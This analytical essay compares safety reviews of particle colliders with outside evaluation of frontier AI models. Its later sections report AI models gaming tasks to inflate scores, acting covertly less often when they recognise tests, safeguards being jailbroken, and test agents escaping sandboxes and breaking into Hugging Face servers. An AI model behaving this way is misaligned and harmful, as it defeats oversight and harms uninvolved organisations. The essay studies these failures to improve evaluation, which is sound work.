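The LHC was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts. To match that collision energy, a cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton, whose rest energy is about 0.94 billion electronvolts, needs about 10^17 electronvolts. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays of at least this energy have hit the Earth since it formed. About 2 × 10^17 collisions would occur in the LHC's two largest detectors combined. Nature has therefore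 repeated the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

A difference in speed weakens the comparison with cosmic rays. In a collider, the two particles' momentum largely cancels, so whatever they produce may be slow enough to stay on Earth, whereas a cosmic ray's products keep most of its speed. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass through the Earth without stopping, so the Earth's survival would not be evidence that such black holes are harmless.

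Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN tried to close this gap. They calculated how fast a stable black hole would grow inside the Earth. If spacetime has seven or more dimensions, the black hole would take billions of years to do any harm. If it has five, the black hole might take only 300,000 years. So they looked for stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and identified eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age. If cosmic rays could make black holes that threatened the Earth, these stars should have disappeared long ago.

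### Who wrote the reviews and who checked them

The laboratories that wanted to run the experiments appointed the authors of all three main reviews.

| Review | Who appointed the authors | Authors | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 1999, revised in 2000 | John Marburger, the laboratory's director | Four physicists from MIT, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study | A physicist at Cambridge, on his own initiative |
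| CERN, 2003 | CERN's director-general | Six physicists, one of them from CERN | CERN's next review group, in 2008 |
| CERN, 2008 | CERN's management | Five physicists, at least four of them from CERN | Five members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee |

Marburger appointed his panel after a reader's letter to *Scientific American* about RHIC. Frank Wilczek, a physicist, had replied that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", which prompted a surge of press inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Wilczek then joined the panel, so at least one member had publicly stated his conclusion before the review. The US Energy Department, which owns Brookhaven, helped to fund the panel members' research.

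A CERN group led by Alvaro de Rújula also studied RHIC and found it safe. CERN could have gained from a delay at a rival laboratory, which makes this conclusion a little more convincing. But CERN was planning similar collisions at the LHC, so finding RHIC dangerous would have threatened its own programme.

CERN described the scientists who wrote its 2003 review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), as independent, although one of them worked there. It did not claim independence for the 2008 group. Instead, the president of CERN's governing council asked the Scientific Policy Committee, which CERN says consists of external scientists, for an independent opinion on that group's work. The committee's panel fully endorsed the review in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, but added that the argument from white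 dwarfs would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders.

The people who wrote and checked the safety reviews came from a small field. Jaffe and colleagues cited research on strange matter by Jes Madsen, who later helped write the 2003 review, and by Peter Braun-Munzinger, who later sat on the panel that checked the 2008 one. This overlap is unsurprising because few other people had studied the subject, but it made shared blind spots more likely.

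### Kent's objection to the numbers

Adrian Kent, the Cambridge physicist, did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing, and that the true risk might be zero. He objected to the reviewers' claims about the upper limits they had derived from cosmic rays. (Kent had a connection of his own, since CERN gave him financial support during this work.)

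In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the authors said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They had derived the limits from the survival of the Moon. Suppose *p* is the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet during its ten-year run, and the Moon has been through the equivalent of *k* such runs. Then:

chance that the Moon survives = e^(−*kp*)

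On the most cautious assumptions behind these limits, *k* was about 10,000. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), effectively zero. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, that chance would be 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore very strong evidence against a large risk but weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. Kent later guessed that the authors had overlooked this difference.

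De Rújula's group made a similar mistake. Its main limit on the risk of disaster was 1 in 50 million over ten years, but it claimed that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Over those 50 million ten-year runs, a risk at the limit would make the Earth's destruction more likely than not.

Kent then calculated how many expected deaths the limits allowed. With about 6 billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the revised Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, means 60,000. Kent thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. British rules on radioactive waste did not allow more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. By the same standard, the yearly risk of killing everyone should be no higher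 than about 1 in 10^15, and lower still if future generations count.

De Rújula replied in *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent took other replies more seriously. One was that RHIC might lead to discoveries that saved lives, but Kent pointed out that this would justify taking a risk, not make the risk negligible. Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories considered comparing the risk with that of a large asteroid, which might have roughly a one in a billion chance of wiping out humanity each year. Kent did not see why an unavoidable risk should justify an avoidable one.

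The Brookhaven authors' reply was better. They dropped the phrase about a comfortable margin and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They based their case on basic physics and argued that evading all the limits required bizarre assumptions about how strangelets form. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), had described several ways around the limits, but he agreed that these did not affect the theoretical arguments.

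So Kent was right about the reassurance, but this gave little reason to think that RHIC was unsafe. A loose upper limit may only mean that too few comparable collisions have occurred in nature to set a tighter one. But as Kent understood it, the government had let RHIC go ahead partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

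### Physicists judging physics

In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) set out the complaint that physicists were judging their own field, beginning with what they had to lose. In 1993 Congress cancelled a half-built American collider that would have been much larger than the LHC, after spending $2 billion on it. Physicists lost their jobs, and some blamed the cancellation partly on disagreement among physicists. Anyone who questioned the safety of the next collider would be threatening colleagues' livelihoods, whoever paid for the review.

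Johnson also showed how the argument about black holes kept changing. In 1999 the Brookhaven panel wrote that an accelerator powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The theory of extra dimensions undermined this claim two years later. The 2003 review conceded that the LHC might make black holes, but argued that they would evaporate at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody has observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, an authority on the subject, and another physicist called its existence an open question. But Unruh also told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN's 2008 review argued that even stable black holes would be harmless.

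Physicists stated each argument with great confidence until somebody found a problem with it. But scientists are supposed to replace weak arguments with stronger ones, and the 2008 safety argument relied much less on untested theory than the 2003 one.

CERN's *The safety of the LHC* answers critics by noting that anonymous referees had reviewed Giddings and Mangano's paper for a leading journal, and that physics societies and several Nobel laureates had endorsed the conclusion. This support is useful, but less so than the number of names suggests, because most of these people were judging the same two papers. CERN's best-known critic, Otto Rössler, who had worked mainly on chaos theory, calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. CERN never formally replied to him, but it arranged for Hermann Nicolai, an expert on gravity at a German institute, to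 comment. Nicolai and a colleague found that Rössler had misunderstood the relevant theory.

Johnson found no physicist who had hidden a danger. He found that Giddings, whom CERN could present as an outsider, had successfully applied in 2006 for a visiting post there and held it in 2009. The paper did not mention this. The connection is minor, and the referees could check the calculations without knowing about it, but disclosing it would not have harmed CERN.

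### If the argument itself is wrong

A calculated risk is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when experts put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, they mean the risk if their argument is sound. The overall risk is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

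In their example, the experts claim a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the experts' argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure.

Mangano told an Oxford conference that the chance of a black-hole disaster was below 1 in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Using that figure for the first term would still leave the overall risk at about one in a million if the other two numbers in the example stayed the same.

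One in a thousand may be a fair guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Physics papers may be more reliable, but the paper by de Rújula's group took about 30 steps to reach its limit, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%. Kent's own paper mistakenly doubled the Brookhaven review's most cautious limit, and he corrected this only in 2015, after Johnson queried the figure.

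In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only observe a planet that has survived, however common such disasters are. They corrected for this using data on when planets form, and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

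The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is as low as 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low.

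It may still be far lower than that. Most mistakes in a safety argument do not make the world more dangerous. The conclusion still held after Tegmark and Bostrom found their flaw, and after the 1999 argument about black holes failed. But these are only two cases, and in both the evidence that the conclusion held was another argument by physicists.

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answered that nobody has proposed a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. People had, however, proposed specific ways that a collider could cause one.

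A second safety argument lowers the estimated risk if it still holds when the first one fails, and Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining several. If Hawking was wrong and black holes are stable, the similar process that would remove their electric charge probably fails too. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived. The argument from white dwarfs is needed only for black holes that are both stable and neutral. Ord and colleagues still did not think the 2008 review should settle the question, and they wanted people from outside theoretical physics to work on the remaining numbers.

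### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The collider reviews cannot show how much the physicists' stake affected their judgment, because nobody gave the same evidence to a second group without a stake. Researchers have made that comparison in experiments on paid reviewers.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit pollution audits by outside firms, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which one group of plants moved to an alternative system and a control group continued as before.

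3ie's *Strengthening environmental audits improves reporting and reduces pollution* (2019) describes several changes that the new system combined. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated the measurements at some plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed a significantly smaller share of plants. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

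The trial shows that the auditors could measure pollution accurately when they had reason to, but not which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Regardless of who pays them, auditors have a strong reason to be honest when they know that somebody may repeat their measurements.

Some of Gujarat's auditors presumably knew that their figures were wrong, so the trial is weaker evidence about reviewers who are biased but sincere.

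### Scarce experts and rare disasters

Not all of this applies to a field like collider safety. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to assign them by lottery. A laboratory could let an outside body select and pay its reviewers, which would remove their stake in the laboratory, but that body would still be choosing mostly from people who wanted particle physics to prosper.

The repeat measurements are even harder to copy. An inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke, but nobody can check a prediction that the Earth will survive by running the experiment many times and counting disasters. A bonus for accuracy has the same problem, because a reviewer who always says "safe" will collect it every time unless the Earth is destroyed, and then nobody will be left to pay or withhold it.

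Outsiders can check the steps of the argument. A mathematician with no stake in colliders can redo a calculation, and an astronomer can confirm the age of a white dwarf. Some steps can also be tested against ordinary events. The case against strangelets at the LHC relied on an assumption about how particles form in such collisions, and the CERN Scientific Policy Committee noted that seven years of data from RHIC supported it. If the data had contradicted it, physicists would have learned, without anyone being harmed, that the argument was flawed.

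Reviewers can be biased by knowing who wants the answer, and this is difficult to prevent because no physicist could review the LHC without knowing what the review was for. Ord and colleagues proposed appointing two teams that would repeatedly criticise each other, one assessing the risk objectively and the other making the best case that the danger is real. If people favour the side they think they are on, a team whose job is to find danger should look harder for it than a team appointed by the laboratory. It may also exaggerate the danger, so somebody else would have to judge between the two teams.

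Kent wanted the acceptable level of risk settled before anyone proposed a particular experiment. He also wanted research on whether the experiment could meet that level to be done well in advance and to include experts who had no stake. Brookhaven instead asked for a safety review when the collider was nearly ready to run, and the reviewers then decided for themselves which numbers were reassuring.

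## Outside evaluators of AI models and their terms of access, 2023–2026

The physicists who reviewed colliders could only check arguments, but reviewers of AI models can usually gather evidence as well. They can give a model thousands of tasks before its release and repeat them under different conditions. How much they learn depends on what the developer lets them see, how long they have and what they may publish. These terms improved considerably between 2023 and 2026, but developers still largely controlled them.

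### What the tests measure

A frontier AI safety evaluation is a set of tests for finding out whether a model could cause serious harm. Evaluators run three main kinds:

- Capability tests measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network.
- Safeguard tests measure how well the developer's protections, such as filters on the model's answers, stand up to someone trying to get round them.
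- Propensity tests measure how the model tends to behave when nobody is trying to misuse it, for example whether it deceives its users or acts against its instructions.

A model may fail a capability test that it could pass with a better setup. Current models work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser, and their success depends partly on how much computing the tester pays for and on the harness, the software that connects them to those tools and tracks their progress. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the scores are only a lower bound on what the models can do.

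Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Safeguard tests depend even more on the tester's skill, because real attackers will try hard to get past the safeguards. The UK institute's experts found a single method that made GPT-5.5 give forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They used OpenAI's coding software to build a harness that applied the method automatically. A less determined team might have missed the method and reported that the safeguards worked.

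Governments have agreed most on how to run the easiest tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives shared advice from nine countries and the European Union. It mainly covers capability tests that a computer can grade, and recommends, for instance, checking a sample of the computer's grades against human judgments. It leaves out safeguard tests, most of the special problems of testing models that act on their own, and propensity tests, such as tests of whether a model would deceive anyone.

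### Pilots that were not audits

In the first half of 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 documentation that the testers could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. The testers also never had the public version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and either improvement might have changed the results.

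METR later stated that it had not audited either model. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally committed to considering its findings before releasing the models. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR wanted to correct the mistaken belief that it was overseeing the companies and would speak up if something was wrong.

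By 2024 critics complained that the companies gave outsiders very little access before release, and that METR seemed to have had no special access since the pilots. Google, however, let outside groups test a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, with the option of turning down its safety filters. There were also practical difficulties. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of scientific and engineering support, and METR could not promise to test every company's models at short notice. But METR thought the companies' unwillingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than its own lack of staff.

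Access has since improved for at least a few organisations. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, have been able to read the written reasoning of its models since GPT-5. Some testers have also had access to versions with fewer safeguards. But *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most evaluators still had only the access of ordinary users at the end of 2025.

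### What each level of access can rule out

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators can question the model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access reveals all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds access to the company's records and staff.

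| Access | What it helps an evaluator find | What the evaluator can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need more skilful testing, and deliberate underperformance |
| The model's reasoning text | Whether a low score came from inability, refusal or holding back | Anything the model does not write down |
| Model internals | Hidden abilities, and signs that the model has recognised a test without mentioning it | Other models, and what the company does in practice |
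| Company records and interviews | Selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice | Deliberate concealment in places the evaluator did not check |

Internal access helps partly because it reveals rare behaviour. A model chooses each token from a list of possibilities with different probabilities. If it would begin a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who can only ask questions will probably never see it, but one who can read the probabilities may notice it on the first attempt. Fine-tuning also helps, because safety training can suppress a dangerous ability without removing it, and a little further training may reveal it.

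The conclusions evaluators can honestly reach vary accordingly. At the lowest of the four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators largely trust the company's statements and might say that they found no evidence of a certain ability in three weeks of testing. At the next level, they spend months repeating some of the company's tests and checking that it followed its rules for releasing the model. They could detect sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret model or a sophisticated fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the lowest level costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more. The two higher levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, but the paper judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible.

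Evaluators also need time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

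### When the model recognises the test

Outside evaluators' strongest argument for deeper access is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators should now assume this awareness is always present and affects the results of any black-box test.

The best evidence in it comes from an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it acted covertly. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers made these changes themselves, the results are good evidence that reasoning about being tested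 made o3 act covertly less often. They are weaker evidence of how often it did so in ordinary use, since the runs with edited reasoning were still tests. O3 is also an old model by the standards of 2026.

Newer models may recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Using another tool, which translates internal states into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned it. The 6.5% and 16% figures depend on the tools' accuracy. If the tools are accurate, an outsider who could see only the reasoning text would have missed most of the awareness in Mythos Preview.

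Even a good result can be hard to interpret. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model answered nearly all of them correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming deliberately. But Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The high score may therefore reflect either honesty or recognition of a test of honesty. OpenAI fairly reported both findings in its playbook, since the score alone would have looked more reassuring.

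Some simple arithmetic shows why running more tests does not solve this. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* when it does not recognise a test, and always behaves well when it does. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests:

chance of *n* clean tests in a row = (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n*

Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises none of 300 tests, the chance that it passes them all is about 5%, so a clean record would be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If it recognises half the tests, the chance rises to 22%, and if it recognises nine in ten, to 74%. If it recognises every test, it will always have a clean record, no matter how many tests are run.

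Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the raw reasoning text, the ability to fine-tune, versions with weaker safety training, and access to internal states. Anthropic has suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in two of its models, and found that some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Apollo argues that if a company uses a method like this in its own tests, outside evaluators should get something equivalent.

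Apollo tests models for all the leading developers, so it would benefit from rules that gave evaluators more access. But much of its evidence comes from the developers, whom those rules would burden. The case for giving evaluators the same tools as a developer's own testers seems particularly good, because the developer has already built those tools and decided that its own tests need them.

### Why companies hold back

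Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but take the companies' security concerns seriously. Someone who can see token probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and design, which are trade secrets. A malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that never refuses requests. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access, often just before a release, when they are busiest.

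The companies can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. They can keep the model on their own servers and let evaluators examine its internal states through a controlled connection, or have them work on the premises. They can also give evaluators temporary accounts and record everything they open. More ambitious technology that hides each side's secrets from the other is less ready. OpenMined, which develops such tools, has tried one with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

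Security is a better reason for limiting what evaluators see than for controlling what they publish. In 2025 OpenAI released extracts from its agreements with evaluators. One requires evaluators to submit any publication for written approval, and treats unreleased models' answers and the agreement's terms as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the extract does not restrict refusals to those grounds. Another extract lets researchers publish results from publicly released models without approval, but by then the results can no longer influence the decision to release the model.

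By contrast, the Canadian government guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible by default, including enough for others to judge the evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it.

Payment is less of a problem than publication. OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators and says that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no pay for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR therefore has no fee to lose, but a company could still decline to invite it back.

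### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained better terms in its most ambitious assessment so far. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, including models unavailable to the public. Most earlier evaluations dealt with a single model approaching release. METR instead assessed each company's use of AI as a whole, because an agent that writes code inside the company could do harm long before the company sells it.

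Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own tests and drew on published research and on an exercise in which an embedded team attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. It then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

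METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: whether the agents had the skills for it.
- Motive: whether they might attempt it.
- Opportunity: whether they could succeed despite the company's security and monitoring.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected agents to become substantially better at this within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The warning was plausible, since agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July.

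The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before its planned publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under earlier agreements, METR had needed approval to publish certain evaluations.

METR also listed the weaknesses of its arrangement:

- Any company could leave without the public knowing, at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information.
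- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it thought a redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without saying where.
- METR relies on good relationships with the companies. This affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
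- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and it is hard to imagine Ernest Titterton publishing such a list of weaknesses about his safety committee. But they matter. A company could leave silently, so readers cannot tell whether only four took part or a fifth dropped out when it saw what its private report was likely to contain. Being able to leave also gave the remaining companies some leverage, even if none of them mentioned it.

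Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good practice if the rule also applies to flattering claims. METR does not say whether it applied the rule to them. A reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with a company may unknowingly examine criticism more strictly than praise, as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiments seemed to do.

These problems affect the report's two main findings differently. No company wanted to hear that its agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, so a desire to please the companies can't explain that finding. The finding that such a deployment would not be very robust is more reassuring and depends more on what the companies told METR about their defences, so it warrants more caution. Customers and regulators could not have learned from the report which of the four companies was most at risk.

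### The industry's proposed standards

Developers have also proposed how outside evaluators should work. In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking its reasoning. They can test the model by different methods, which the Forum calls robustness. They can also supplement the developer's team, for example by supplying a biologist.

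Assessments done for these purposes vary a good deal in how much independent evidence they provide. An assessor who repeats the developer's tests may find scoring errors but will probably miss whatever those tests miss. The Forum notes that reviewing documents shows how a safeguard should work, not how it performs under stress. Assessors who use methods different from the developer's are more likely to find an unexpected danger, and the Forum accepts that they typically need more hands-on access. But it also wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and the developer decides when to involve them and how deeply.

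OpenAI's playbook focuses on measurement. OpenAI wants evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, because a fair comparison between two models needs the same harness for both, while an estimate of a model's maximum capability needs the best harness available. It also wants reports to describe the model, its tools, its safeguards and the budget, and to explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, test questions the model had already seen, and deliberate underperformance.

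This is good advice, and a report that followed it would be much easier to check than a score alone. The playbook does not settle how evaluators should test for misalignment, where evaluation awareness is most damaging. It also includes little about independence. An evaluator could follow every recommendation even if the company had chosen the evaluator, allowed four days for the work and insisted on approving the report's text.

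OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding software, which users will often work through. Shared tools can hide shared errors, as the National Academies committee warned about software checks, but evaluators remain free to add other tools. The bigger danger in a capability test is usually that an outsider fails to bring out all that the model can do, so help from the people who know it best should lead to fewer false assurances.

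*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requirements for independence that become stricter as the level of assurance rises. From the third level up, someone other than the company must pay the auditor. The Forum and OpenAI propose nothing similar, and neither suggests that an evaluator should be able to stop a release.

### How a model differs from a bomb

A developer can change an AI model, its tools or its filters at any time after a review, whereas the Nevada panel reviewed one device in one hole, and the explosion destroyed both. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A longer review does not fully solve this, because the developer may alter the model during the review, and the evaluators may approve a version that the developer never releases.

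In Nevada, the laboratory had to report the day before each nuclear test whether the crew had filled the hole as planned. A similar check can work for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors use statistical signatures to check that the model on sale is the one they examined, and that an approval lapse after any important change to the model. Evaluators and companies have not yet agreed which changes are important.

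The Nevada planners also buried each device deep enough for the largest explosion it could credibly produce, not the one they expected. The equivalent for AI is to test a model with the best harness and the largest budget that a capable attacker might have. This is harder because a bomb's yield has a physical limit, whereas a model's performance may keep rising as testers spend more. Evaluators can therefore often say only how dangerous a model was at the budget they tested.

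Evaluators can run the same AI test thousands of times, a great advantage over the Nevada panel, whose record was too short to show how much the panel had helped. But unlike a bomb, an AI model may behave better because it is being tested. The Mark 14 torpedo is a closer comparison, since its depth recorder showed the set depth even when the torpedo was running too deep. A fishing net exposed the fault because it did not share the recorder's error. Evaluators of AI models similarly need evidence that does not depend on the model failing to recognize the test, such as the model's internal states or records of what it did in real use.

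Harm involving an AI model may also be invisible, whereas a leak like Baneberry's was visible within minutes. By definition, nobody at the company knows about a rogue deployment while it is happening, and a thief could copy a model without removing anything. Developers therefore have less reason than the Nevada laboratories did to fear immediate exposure, and a period without visible accidents is weaker evidence of safety.

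Radioactive iodine in milk is a better parallel for AI than a venting, because it was invisible and someone had to sample the milk in time to detect it. The Public Health Service, a separate agency, sampled milk routinely, before anyone knew which samples would matter. The equivalent for AI would be logs of what models do and how companies use their computers, kept so that the developer cannot secretly edit them. Developers now hold nearly all of this evidence.

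Some precautions from earlier weapons tests are of little use in testing AI models. Distance does not protect anyone from software connected to the internet, and there is no equivalent of waiting for the wind to change. Containment still matters because tests of hacking ability can go wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside evaluators.

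The nuclear safeguard that AI evaluators could copy most easily is having each reviewer record a separate judgment. Each member of the Nevada panel gave a separate grade and statement, and all of them went to the officials who approved the test. AI evaluators usually publish one agreed text for the whole organisation, sometimes after the AI company has approved it. If each senior evaluator recorded a judgment under their own name, and the company's board had to read them all before a release, editing would be much less likely to remove doubts. This would not require access to any more secrets.

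## AI testing accidents and the rules for outside auditors, 2025–2026

To find out how well an AI model can hack, a developer has to let it try, usually without the filters that would stop it from helping a criminal. The developer runs these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. In 2026, models escaped from some sandboxes, others had never been properly isolated, and tests began to harm uninvolved organisations.

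Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed and then entered outside organisations' systems (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, and Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests. An outside contractor ran some of the tests.

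A test can therefore still be unsafe when outsiders run it. The UK AI Security Institute has published its own incident report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. Each additional tester adds another place where a sandbox can fail. As a hypothetical example, if six organisations each had an independent 5% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Rules that require outside testing should also cover how the outsiders contain their tests.

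### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented accident began with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI was using it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI ran the tests without some of the usual safeguards. In its technical report of 26 August, it argued that the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

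OpenAI had several warnings. By mid-May, agents in training runs were leaving one another messages in a shared software service, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. The agents continued until the service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

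The next day, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It didn't connect the break-in with its own tests until 20 July, after another alarm.

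The monitoring worked in June, but staff misjudged how serious the behaviour was. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. An outside reviewer with a veto might have stopped the test, but only if someone at OpenAI had passed on the alarm.

### Two reports on one accident

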